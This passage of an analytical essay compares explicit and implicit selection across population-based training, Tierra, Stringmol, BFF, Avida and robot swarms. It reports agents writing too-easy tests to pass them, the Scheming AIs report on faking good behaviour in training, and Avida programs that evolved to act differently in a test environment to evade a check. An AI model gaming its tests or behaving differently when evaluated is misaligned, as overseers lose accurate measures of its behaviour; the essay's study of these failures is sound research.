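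The result also depends on the simulation's settings. It held as long as readers started out fairly evenly divided among the types and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests. In the main runs, the rate was 0.03 for loyalty and 0.003 for interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under PBT, although there were 20 recommenders and only ten steps between copying rounds. Without PBT, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because the audiences diverge, and what works for one may fail for another.

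### Later work on the same problem

Work since 2020 has mostly used the experiment's idea without repeating the experiment. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the term auto-induced distributional shift to recommenders that change users' preferences, and warns that the shift can deepen when developers retrain a model on the altered data. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) studies how fast data can change, when the learner itself is changing it, before the usual statistical guarantees fail. Neither reports a new test of whether PBT favours agents that improve their own surroundings.

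*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving the prisoner's dilemma to language models but reports no results. The test was designed for training methods, and it is unclear how to tell a finished model what its goal is. If a prompt explains the game, the model's answer may depend on the wording. The model might also cooperate because it imitates people in its training data who plan ahead. The paper therefore suggests fine-tuning the model on the game instead, with rewards for the present step only, and treats cooperation after this training as a serious warning sign.

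*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, cites the PBT result when it distinguishes two meanings of "episode". One is the unit of time a designer chooses to call an episode, such as a single game. The other is the period over which an action's consequences affect training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer's unit is one step, but selection under PBT also depends on the previous step. *Scheming AIs* adds that outer layers of selection like PBT may be much weaker than the training inside them. In Krueger and colleagues' test, copying was strong enough to overcome training, but each agent had only one number to learn and copying could happen after every step. There would be far fewer opportunities for copying in a population of eight large language models with long intervals between copies.

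The difference between the two kinds of episode matters for safety methods that rely on short-sighted training. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also cautions that it isn't always obvious whether a system is short-sighted. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues trained language-model agents on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of its future usefulness. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write tests that were too easy. MONA did not, because its reward for the code gave the agent no credit for its earlier choice of tests.

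PBT could undo this protection. If a developer copied the agents whose code passed most of their own tests, agents that wrote easy tests would have an advantage again, even though each still trained under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also found that agents can again learn to exploit the reward over several steps if the overseer's approval depends on what actually happened after an action.

### Explicit or implicit selection?

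Cooperation spread under population-based training (PBT) although the designer wanted defection, and the game's rewards never changed. Whether this was explicit or implicit selection depends on what caused the cooperative agents' weights to be copied more often.

PBT's copying rule supports the explicit reading. The rule uses only the reward on the last step of the interval, whatever an agent has done to its surroundings. If PBT ignored the rewards and gave every agent equal odds of being copied, cooperation would bring no extra copies. On this reading, the fault is a kind of proxy failure in the score, which includes the benefit of an earlier action that the designer wanted agents to ignore.

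The rewards alone did not produce cooperation, which supports the implicit reading. Agents with the same rewards but no copying between them learned to defect. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward on every step it was chosen, yet it spread under PBT because later members of a cooperating lineage inherit the conditions that earlier members created. No designer scored agents on how good a slot they left behind. Krueger and colleagues give this reading some support by calling performance metrics "incomplete specifications", which specify the designer's ends while the choice of algorithm helps determine the means.

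Looking several rounds ahead strengthens the implicit case. Suppose two agents both cooperated last time and cooperate now, so both score 0. One cooperates 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The second will probably do better on the next step, because it is likely to defect and collect the benefit of its last cooperation. After that, as long as both agents keep their places and cooperation rates, the first averages −0.05 per step and the second −0.45. Although their scores are equal now, the first should leave more copies in the long run because it maintains better conditions for itself.

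But those later copies still depend on later scores, so the selection is explicit by the definitions from the first section. A designer could check this by subtracting one point from the score whenever the slot's previous action was cooperation. An agent's average score would then be −1/2 − p/2, and PBT would favour defection. If cooperators still left more copies than defectors with the same corrected score, for instance because cooperation made their slots harder to overwrite, there would be implicit selection as well.

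PBT improves the designer's specified score rather than overriding it. The average score rises from −1/2 when everyone defects to 0 when everyone cooperates, but this cooperation defeats the purpose of the short-sighted training.

The prisoner's dilemma experiment shows that copying the best scorers can reverse what a training rule teaches without any change in the rewards, but it does not show that anything except the score caused the copying. The success of context swapping is consistent with both readings, because under each the advantage comes from an agent's own earlier actions. The corrected score could distinguish them, since it removes that advantage from the comparison while leaving each agent in its own surroundings.

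## Artificial-life systems without a scored objective

In population-based training, separate code scores the networks and copies them. Some systems in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, have no score, and their programs copy themselves or each other. Heritable differences in how many copies these programs leave seem to amount to implicit selection, although a designer still strongly affects which programs spread by deciding how the system shares processor time and when it deletes programs.

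### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. He started each run with one handwritten program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and works out its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
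3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which turns the block into a separate program with its own simulated processor.

A program can write only to its own memory and to the block it is filling, but it can read and execute any other program's code. Ray used a simulated computer partly for safety, because programs that evolved in a real machine's code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

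In Ray's system, a component called the slicer gives each program a short turn on the processor, one after another. Once memory is about 80 per cent full, the reaper deletes programs from the front of a queue, which new programs join at the back. A program that causes an error moves one place forward, unless the program ahead has made more errors. A program can move one place back by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions.

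Mutation flips about one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy. Its descendants fill the memory after about 400,000 instructions, when they number about 375. From then on, most programs reproduce only once before the reaper deletes them. A program can therefore gain an advantage by copying faster, getting more processor time or staying away from the front of the reaper's queue.

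### How the slicer selects for length

Ray made the number of instructions a program executes per turn proportional to its length L raised to a power p. Copying takes time roughly proportional to L, so

replication rate ∝ L^p / L = L^(p − 1).

Suppose a program executes 10 instructions for each one it copies, and the slicer always gives a program of length 80 a turn of 20 instructions.

| p | Turn at length 40 | Turn at length 80 | Turns per copy at length 40 | Turns per copy at length 80 |
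|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 instructions | 20 instructions | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 instructions | 20 instructions | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 instructions | 20 instructions | 80 | 40 |

The shorter program copies itself twice as fast as the longer one at p = 0 and half as fast at p = 2. At p = 0 the slicer allocates time without regard to length, but selection still favours short programs because they take less time to copy, so the allocation has to depend on length to be neutral.

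Ray reports the long-term results in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. When the slicer favoured short programs, they stopped shrinking at lengths of 22, 27 and 30 in different runs. The program of length 22 executed only 146 instructions to copy itself, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. When the slicer favoured long programs, lengths usually rose to the upper hundreds, and in one run they passed 23,000.

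The neutral setting gave a less predictable result. Program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million instructions. Longer programs have a small advantage that the formula leaves out. Of the 839 instructions the ancestor executes to replicate, 800 copy its code and 39 perform fixed tasks such as measuring its length. A program of length 400 with the same 39 fixed instructions would execute 4,039, so at p = 1 it would replicate about 4 per cent faster. Ray does not establish whether this advantage caused the jump.

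Programs also evolved ways to get more processor time from the slicer. At the end of a run of 15 billion instructions, Ray examined a program of length 36 that had doubled its share of processor time. It also copied three instructions instead of one in each pass through its copying loop, which reduced the number of instructions executed per instruction copied from 10 to 6.

### Parasites and hyperparasites

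The first parasite in Ray's account arose from a single flipped bit. In Tierra, a short pattern follows each jump instruction in place of an address, and the processor looks for the nearest matching pattern in memory. In the ancestor, one pattern marks the start of the copying routine and another marks the end of the program. The flipped bit turned the first pattern into the second, so the program measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced an offspring of that length that lacked the copying routine.

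The offspring can still reproduce if a nearby program contains the routine it lacks. When it calls that routine, the processor searches the surrounding 200 to 400 instructions for a copy. This parasite does not damage its host, but the two compete. Given equal processor time, the parasite reproduces about 1.8 times as fast because it has 45 instructions to copy instead of 80.

This advantage disappears when hosts become rare. The parasites' calls then fail, and the errors move the parasites up the reaper's queue. As the parasites die, the hosts recover. The two populations can rise and fall in this way indefinitely.

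Over about a billion instructions, which Ray's larger machines could execute in roughly 17 hours, further types appeared:

| Type | Length | How it reproduces or resists |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Eliminates the 45-instruction parasite when the two grow together |
| New parasite | 51 | Coexists with the resistant host |
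| Hyperparasite | 80 | Makes parasites copy it |
| Social hyperparasite | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Captures control as it passes between social programs |

When a parasite calls a hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and loads the hyperparasite's location and length into it. From then on, that processor copies the hyperparasite. This gives the hyperparasite a larger share of processor time, and in Ray's runs hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were closely related, so a program usually had similar neighbours, and shorter programs that depended on such neighbours could spread.

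In one of Ray's experiments, a community of programs kept more of its diversity when a parasite was present. Ray started with programs of 20 different lengths and switched mutation off. After 30 million instructions, only 8 lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite's.

### Stringmol

*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) describes Stringmol as a system in which programs copy each other instead of themselves. Two strings of instructions bind together, and one, the replicator, copies the other symbol by symbol. Strings also decay at random, so a type disappears unless replicators keep copying it. Parasites can destroy the entire population.

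A parasite is a string that a replicator copies but that cannot copy the replicator. It needs only the part that binds to the replicator, so it can be short and quick to copy. In early experiments any string could meet any other, and parasites spread until the population died out. Selection favoured strings that replicators copied quickly, even though the population depended on strings that copied others.

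Hickinbotham and colleagues then placed the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, where each could bind only to its neighbours. Each run began with 100 handwritten replicators. Replicators spread into empty cells in waves and parasites followed, so the replicators at the front could escape. This protection often failed, and 12 of the 20 runs went extinct. The other 8 were still going after two million time steps.

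Replicators also evolved to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, a replicator rewrote its own code symbol by symbol, usually without changing it. This step takes the same time whether the partner is long or short, so it reduces the advantage of a short parasite. For example, if copying takes 60 steps for another replicator and 20 for a parasite, the parasite is copied three times as fast. If the replicator first spends 60 steps on itself, the times become 120 and 80, and the parasite is copied only 1.5 times as fast.

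Some replicators evolved a check in which they passed control to a partner and copied it only if its code passed control back. This works like a gate, although nobody designed it. Parasites that could pass the check soon appeared, mostly as mutated replicators that had kept the necessary code. In one run, further checks reduced parasites to 323 of 5,671 reactions. Once parasites were rare, the checks no longer brought much benefit, so replicators lost them and parasites became common again.

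### Computational Life

Tierra and Stringmol both start with handwritten replicators. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested whether replicators would arise from random programs. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs were in BFF, a version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck in which a program can rewrite its own text. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system does the following:

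1. It pairs programs at random and joins each pair end to end.
2. It runs the joined text as one program, up to a fixed limit.
3. It cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the population.

The number of programs is fixed, so a program can multiply only by overwriting others. Suppose a replicator comes first in half of its pairings, overwrites its partner each time, and survives the other pairings undamaged. Its copies then increase 1.5-fold per epoch at first and fill half the population in about 30 epochs.

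Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by measuring how far they could compress the whole population, because many copies of one program compress well. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, replicators took over within 16,000 epochs. They also ran several controls:

| Condition | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs with background mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| No background mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
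| No background mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random programs with background mutation, short run | 128 | 0.3% |
| One handwritten replicator added, short run | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that few populations started with a successful replicator, and replicators arose even in runs without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

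The choice of programming language strongly affects whether replicators emerge. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, where the shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. None appeared in a variant that allows a 25-byte replicator either. Handwritten replicators, however, often took over in both SUBLEQ and the variant.

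Random search can also find replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs this way and then evolved them further with genetic programming. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Computational Life* by the same Google team, compares random search with program interaction. To test each program for self-replication, they ran it next to random bytes and checked whether its copies still worked after several generations.

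| How the system produces programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, with frequencies measured in BFF runs | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it is the distance between corresponding positions in the two programs. Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as roughly 25 times as efficient as interaction, but their counts of programs tested give a factor of 53.

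These results weaken the 2024 conclusion but don't reverse it. Interaction produced replicators about six times as fast as completely random bytes. The faster random methods used byte frequencies that the researchers had measured in successful runs or chosen to make replicators likelier. However, their advantage doesn't depend on replacing whole programs. With the most favourable frequencies and a mutation rate of one byte in 200, random mutation still needed only 1.9 million programs.

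Interaction is essential for replicators to spread. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined too many previously copied pieces of code, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

The 2024 experiments recorded takeovers by replicators, while the 2026 experiments recorded their first appearances. If one random program in 29 million is a replicator, about 0.45 per cent of populations of 131,072 contain one at the start. If those replicators take over 22 per cent of the time, as the handwritten one did, about one run in 1,000 should end in a takeover. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observed three in 1,000, though some of those replicators may have arisen after the start. The comparison is rough because the two papers mainly used different versions of BFF.

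### Is a death rule a score?

Neither BFF experiment deletes programs, but many systems do, and a deletion rule can closely resemble a score. In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) evolved small neural networks to control games and simulated robots "without any notion of reward or objectives".

In the simplest task, a network moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The population lives in a row of 32 cells. At every time step, each network has a fixed chance of producing a slightly altered copy in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. If the pole falls too far, the system deletes that network. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 networks, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row.

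This death rule could reasonably be called a score. If a network has a 1 per cent chance of copying itself at each step and always has an empty cell beside it, it leaves an average of one copy in 100 steps and 15 in 1,500. An algorithm that measured lifespan and awarded copies in proportion to it would have much the same effect.

The deletion rule can also fail in the way a fitness score does. In Pong, the system deleted a network when its opponent scored. Networks evolved to hold the paddle in a position from which the rally never ended, so neither side won. In Space Invaders, where the game ends once every alien is dead, networks left the last one alive. Schmidgall and Hays then repaired the Pong rule as a designer would repair a faulty fitness score, by also requiring networks to score points regularly to survive. The networks then began to score.

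On the other hand, the system never calculates a lifespan or compares two networks. The number of copies also depends on empty cells. Once every network keeps its pole up and the row is full, copying stops, so there is no further pressure to balance the pole better, whereas a ranking could still separate good networks from slightly better ones.

Every population in a finite memory has to remove or overwrite something, so if every rule for doing this counted as a score, no artificial-life system would lack one. In the University of Delaware magazine Messenger, Ray says he predefined almost nothing in Tierra beyond its "physics and chemistry". But Tierra's reaper, which kills programs to free memory, counts their errors, and Hickinbotham and colleagues include Tierra among systems that impose an explicit fitness function to maintain the population.

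The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular trait than for a whole system. If the designer replaced the death rule with random deletion at the same average rate, networks that balance the pole would lose their advantage. Their spread therefore depends on the designer's test, so this is explicit selection by a pass-or-fail score, like the viability limits in Mattiussi and Floreano's algorithm. In Tierra, random deletion would remove the penalty for errors, but short parasites would still copy faster than their hosts when turns are equal, so their spread is mainly due to implicit selection.

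The same distinction applies to the slicer. At p = 2, Ray's rule gives longer programs extra time because they are longer, which effectively scores length. At p = 0, every program gets the same time, so short programs gain their advantage from the copying itself. A system can therefore have "no fitness function", in the sense that its code never ranks variants, even when a designer's test determines which ones spread.

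### Ray's claim about creativity

Ray left out a score because, in his words, "artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection." He argues that the designer has to decide in advance how selection will work if programs cannot replicate themselves. Self-replicating programs can find ways to exploit each other that no designer would have thought of.

Resistance to parasites, which nobody programmed into Tierra or Stringmol, is good evidence for part of this claim. In Tierra, it had no value until parasites existed, so a designer writing a score for the ancestor would have had no reason to reward it. In Stringmol, a score for fast copying would have penalised the slower copying that helped replicators survive.

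Selection can also respond to new opponents when there is a score, as it did in Hillis's experiment with sorting programs and evolving tests. Rules set by designers can produce unexpected solutions too. In one of Schmidgall and Hays's tasks, a robot arm had to reach a series of targets to get energy. It evolved to spin rapidly while folding and extending, so it reached every possible target without aiming. If the death rule counts as a score, artificial selection produced this solution.

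Selection without a score also has limits. Tierra evolved an impressive copying loop that handles three instructions at a time, but programmers already used that technique. Its runs stopped improving at different program lengths, which Ray attributes to local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The possible interactions also depended on the designer's choices, since parasites could reproduce only because Ray let programs execute each other's code.

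These experiments support the claim that selection without a score can produce strategies its designer did not foresee, but not the stronger claim that artificial selection can never do as well. A fair test would run both kinds of selection in the same programming language and judge the results by a measure of creativity agreed in advance.

Ray wanted to use artificial selection for practical tasks, because the programs that evolved in Tierra did "no useful work". He proposed inserting parts of ordinary software into self-copying programs and giving them processor time according to how well and how efficiently that software ran. Avida, a later system, similarly gives programs extra processor time for performing computations.

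## Self-copying populations with a designer's reward added

In Avida, both kinds of selection act on the same population. Its programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, so a program can spread by copying faster. It can also spread by performing tasks that the designer rewards with extra processor time. Both advantages increase the number of copies a program makes in a given period, so researchers can compare their strengths.

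### Merit and gestation time

Avida is a software platform for experiments with self-replicating, evolving programs (Ofria, Bryson and Wilke, 2009, *Avida*). A program is a sequence of instructions, usually drawn from a set of 26. Besides copying itself, a program can read numbers, compute with them and output the results (LaBar, Adami and Hintze, 2015, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*). If an output correctly answers one of the designer's logic problems, Avida runs the program faster.

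*Merit* sets a program's share of processor time, so a program with twice the merit executes twice as many instructions in the same period. *Gestation time* is the number of instructions, or cycles, that a program executes to produce one offspring. Together they give

replication rate = merit / gestation time.

The *Avida ED LabBook*, a workbook for students, uses the same formula but calls gestation time "offspring cost".

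A rewarded task raises merit, but the code for it usually takes time to execute and copy. Suppose a program has a merit of 100 and a gestation time of 150 cycles, and a mutation adds a task that doubles its merit.

| Program | Merit | Gestation time | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the task | 100 | 150 | 0.67 |
| With the task, short code | 200 | 250 | 0.80 |
| With the task, break-even | 200 | 300 | 0.67 |
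| With the task, long code | 200 | 350 | 0.57 |

With a gestation time of 250 cycles, the program with the task makes 1.2 copies in the time its rival makes one, so the task spreads. At 350 cycles it makes only 0.86 copies, and the population loses the task even though the designer still rewards it. Average merit then falls, so this is an override. In general, a task whose reward multiplies merit by m spreads only if it multiplies gestation time by less than m.

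LaBar and colleagues call selection in Avida implicit because faster replicators have a better chance of leaving offspring. Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, also calls the task rewards implicit, since they work only by speeding programs up. In the sense used here, extra merit produces explicit selection, even though no code ranks the programs, because it comes from the designer's test of a program's output. A shorter gestation time produces implicit selection because it helps a program whether or not the designer rewards anything.

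### The evolution of EQU

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex function can evolve from simpler ones. They rewarded nine logic functions that each take one or two 32-bit strings. The hardest, EQU (short for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. A program earns the reward only if all 32 bits are right, and only once in its life.

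The only logic instruction was "nand", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so programs had to build every other logic function from it. Performing a function that needs at least n nand operations multiplied a program's merit by 2^n. The two simplest functions, NOT and NAND, need one operation and doubled merit, while EQU needs five and multiplied it by 32.

Processor time was also proportional to a program's length, much as at Tierra's neutral slicer setting, so long programs were not at a general disadvantage. A program's replication rate was therefore its rewards multiplied by its replication efficiency, which is its length divided by its gestation time. The ancestor had 50 instructions and executed 189 to copy itself, an efficiency of 0.26. Because programs copy one instruction at a time, efficiency cannot exceed 1, so better copying could speed up the ancestor's replication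 at most 3.8-fold. Lenski and colleagues set far larger rewards, worth 32-fold for EQU alone and 2^25-fold, or about 34 million-fold, for all nine functions together.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor, which could replicate but could not perform any logic function. Every newborn program overwrote its parent or one of eight neighbours, chosen at random, which kept the population size constant. Each run lasted for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

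| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving out one or two simpler functions, with ten for each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36 conditions, so no particular simpler function was necessary. The difference between 46 and 34 per cent was not statistically significant.

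When only EQU was rewarded, the reward was as large as before but had no effect, because no program ever performed EQU. Programs therefore did not differ in score, and only implicit selection could act. These populations had smaller genomes and faster generations than those with all nine rewards, and they produced more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. Implicit selection did not override the reward here, because there was no rewarded performance to lose.

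LaBar and colleagues' results suggest that faster copying can be easier to evolve than rewarded tasks. They generated three billion random programs and found 170 that could replicate. When they rewarded no tasks, about 97 per cent of these at least doubled their replication rate within 1,000 generations. In a separate test with nine rewarded tasks, the standard handwritten ancestor, which is 15 instructions long, evolved at least one task in only one of ten 10,000-generation runs. But the outcome depended heavily on the starting program, since all 58 random replicators of the same length evolved at least one task in at least one run.

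The reward for EQU outweighed considerable harm from the mutations that produced it. Lenski and colleagues examined the mutation that first produced EQU in each of the 23 successful populations. Twenty of these mutations destroyed at least one other function, and 13 reduced replication efficiency. Without the reward for EQU, 20 of the 23 would have been harmful. The lost functions had also been rewarded, so losing them reduced fitness under explicit selection. Only the loss of efficiency reduced fitness under implicit selection, and the counts do not measure how much each kind of loss contributed to the harm.

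Lenski and colleagues traced one population mutation by mutation. In one lineage, a mutation destroyed the NAND function and reduced the replication rate by more than half. Only two programs had that genotype, but one of them produced an offspring in which a further mutation created EQU and destroyed AND. Counting only the rewards for these functions, merit halved and then rose eightfold (32/4). When Lenski and colleagues reversed the earlier mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary. A brief fall in one lineage's merit is therefore poor evidence of an override, which concerns the population's average.

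### Programs that stopped copying during a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an account from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, who had trouble preventing programs from replicating faster. He was studying how programs cope with high mutation rates, the subject of the "survival of the flattest" experiment. A program might succeed at such rates because mutations harmed it less or because it performed tasks that sped up its replication, and Ofria wanted to study only the first advantage.

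Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. Avida deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates held steady at first, as he expected, but later began to rise.

He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Programs had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers. They seemed not to replicate at all in the test, so Avida kept them, and they then replicated faster than their ancestors in the population.

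Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Programs now used the randomness to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and, if it passed, could still benefit from the task afterwards.

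A 50 per cent chance can be enough because this test checked only mutants. Suppose a task doubles a program's replication rate and the program performs it in half of its lives. On average, it then replicates 1.5 times as fast as its rivals. At the mutation rates in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, about 20 per cent of the ancestor's copies carry a mutation. If the test rejects half of those, the lineage loses 10 per cent of its copies but still grows 1.35 times as fast as rivals whose copies all pass. The advantage would disappear only if at least two-thirds of its copies were mutants.

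The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any program that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Programs could no longer gain by behaving differently in a separate test, and passing once by luck no longer protected their descendants.

Lehman and colleagues group this story with misspecified fitness functions. The label fits most of the group, which consists of proxy failures. For instance, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, "repaired" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. The tests did not count an empty list as out of order, so a better test would be enough to stop this.

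In Ofria's experiment, the test meant to remove fast replicators also gave wrong results, but passing it did not by itself bring extra copies. The programs copied themselves after the test, so programs with the same result left different numbers of copies. Relative to the test, this is implicit selection. The case is mixed, because some of the extra speed came from task rewards that were also part of the system's design.

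An anecdote like this can show that such an evasion is possible, but not how often to expect it. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 of 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, so striking outcomes are bound to be over-represented. The account doesn't include the number of runs, the replication rates or an analysis of the code that responded to the test inputs. Ofria's repairs do make the explanation more credible, because changing the inputs reduced the problem, as expected if the programs were responding to fixed numbers. To measure how often this happens, a researcher could start many populations from the same ancestor, test half with fixed inputs and half with random ones, and compare each program's replication rate in the test with its rate in the population.

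### Robots that spread controllers by contact

In Avida, a program reproduces by executing its own instructions. In a robot swarm, the number of robots is fixed, but the software that controls them can still spread from one robot to another. Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, simulated such a swarm with no score at all. Their algorithm, mEDEA, runs separately on each robot:

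1. A small neural network steers the robot for 400 time steps. The network's weights are its genome.
2. The robot continually broadcasts this genome, and any robot within a short distance stores a copy.
3. At the end of the 400 steps, the robot deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it and starts again.

A robot that has stored no genomes stays still until a passing robot supplies one.

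The random choice gives an advantage to genomes that reach many robots. If every robot stores four genomes, a genome that reaches eight robots leaves two copies on average, while one that reaches four leaves one. Genomes therefore spread if they keep their robots working and steer them towards other robots.

Bredeche and Montanier ran 100 simulations with 100 robots each. For the first 75 generations, the robots could not run out of energy. For the next 75, each robot used one unit of energy per step and gained 100 units from each food item, so it needed four items per generation to break even. Food regrew up to ten times more slowly when all the robots were active. After the change, the number of active robots and the number of genomes each received both fell, then quickly recovered. The population died out in three runs.

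The recovery is incomplete evidence of self-sufficiency, because the simulation refilled robots that had run out of energy. Such a robot lost its genome but could accept a new one. On average, the robots gathered about as much energy as they used. Bredeche and Montanier suggest that gathering more might have left the robots less time to meet each other.

Without a score, they also needed another way to tell whether later genomes were better. They took one genome from each of ten randomly chosen generations, loaded each into ten robots, switched off mutation, let the genomes spread for 100 generations and counted the copies. In more than 1,000 of these "battles", genomes from later generations generally left more copies than early ones. This measure is close to realised fitness, so it shows that the genomes became better at spreading, but not that they became useful to anyone.

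### Adding credit for a task

Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, added a task to mEDEA. In their version, MONEE, a robot that reaches the end of its life stops for 200 steps and becomes an "egg", which receives genomes from passing robots. Each genome arrives with a count of the pucks its robot has collected so far. The egg ranks the genomes by this count, and a higher rank brings a better chance of becoming the parent. A genome's expected number of copies is therefore

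eggs reached × chance of being chosen in each egg.

Differences in the first factor come from the robots' behaviour in the arena, as in mEDEA. The second factor depends on the designer's score.

Haasdijk and colleagues simulated 100 robots in an arena with 150 red and 150 green pucks for a million time steps, and repeated the run 64 times. The robots collected far more pucks when the eggs used the counts than in control runs, where the eggs chose at random. The number of genomes reaching eggs levelled off at about 40 per 1,000 steps in both versions, so selection for the task did not make the robots worse at spreading their genomes.

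Haasdijk and colleagues point out that the task and the environment did not conflict. Moving about brings a robot to more eggs and more pucks. The score and the unscored trait were therefore positively correlated, so implicit selection helped raise the score.

Haasdijk and colleagues also tried to measure the two selection pressures over time. Early in the runs, robots that travelled further were more likely to have offspring. After about 200,000 steps, offspring depended more clearly on the number of pucks. They draw no general conclusion about which pressure is stronger, because distance and pucks vary together. They also used p-values, which are a poor guide to the strength of selection because they indicate how hard it would be to explain an association by chance and depend on the number of robots.

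A further experiment did set the environment against the designers' goal of having the population collect both colours. Robots now moved more slowly if they mixed colours, down to half speed for an even mixture, so specialists could reach more pucks and more eggs. When eggs used only the total number of pucks, most populations ended up collecting almost only one colour, because the total included no reward for balance to offset the advantage of specialising.

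Haasdijk and colleagues corrected this with a "market mechanism", in which each egg gives more credit for the scarcer colour. If the genomes in an egg report 60 green pucks and 20 red ones in total, each red puck counts three times as much as a green one. With this rule, populations collected the two colours in roughly equal amounts, which was a secondary aim. But when the environment put very strong pressure on robots to specialise, it overrode the correction, and most populations again concentrated on one colour.

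### Poisonous pucks

In a follow-up, Haasdijk put the task in direct conflict with survival by making each puck shorten the collecting robot's remaining life by a fixed percentage. At a poison level of 10 per cent, a robot with 1,000 steps left would have 900 after one puck and 810 if it immediately picked up another. A shorter life meant fewer chances to reach eggs. He tested levels of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent, with 32 runs each, and repeated the series with eggs that did not use the puck counts.

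Robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks when the counts did not matter. When the counts did matter, the designer's task prevailed over survival, and robots went on collecting. Even at the 50 per cent poison level, they gathered more pucks than the control robots did when the pucks were harmless. The total fell as the poison level rose, partly because the robots spent less of their time active. Per step of active life, they collected at almost the same rate at every level up to 20 per cent, and the rate dropped clearly, though moderately, only at 50 per cent.

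The selection rule helps to explain why. Each egg in this experiment drew two genomes at random and chose the one with more pucks. Among rivals with equal counts, a robot wins half of its comparisons. If one more puck puts it ahead of all of them, it wins every comparison, which doubles its chance of becoming the parent. If the number of eggs a robot reaches is proportional to its remaining life, the extra puck pays off as long as

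2 × (1 − poison level) > 1,

that is, at any level below 50 per cent. This is the same kind of break-even as in Avida, with remaining life in place of gestation time. At exactly 50 per cent, getting ahead of equal rivals brings no net gain, but a robot that falls behind them loses every comparison. That could explain why the robots kept collecting even at the highest level. The calculation is only a rough guide, since it assumes that one puck decides every comparison and that every egg receives at least two genomes.

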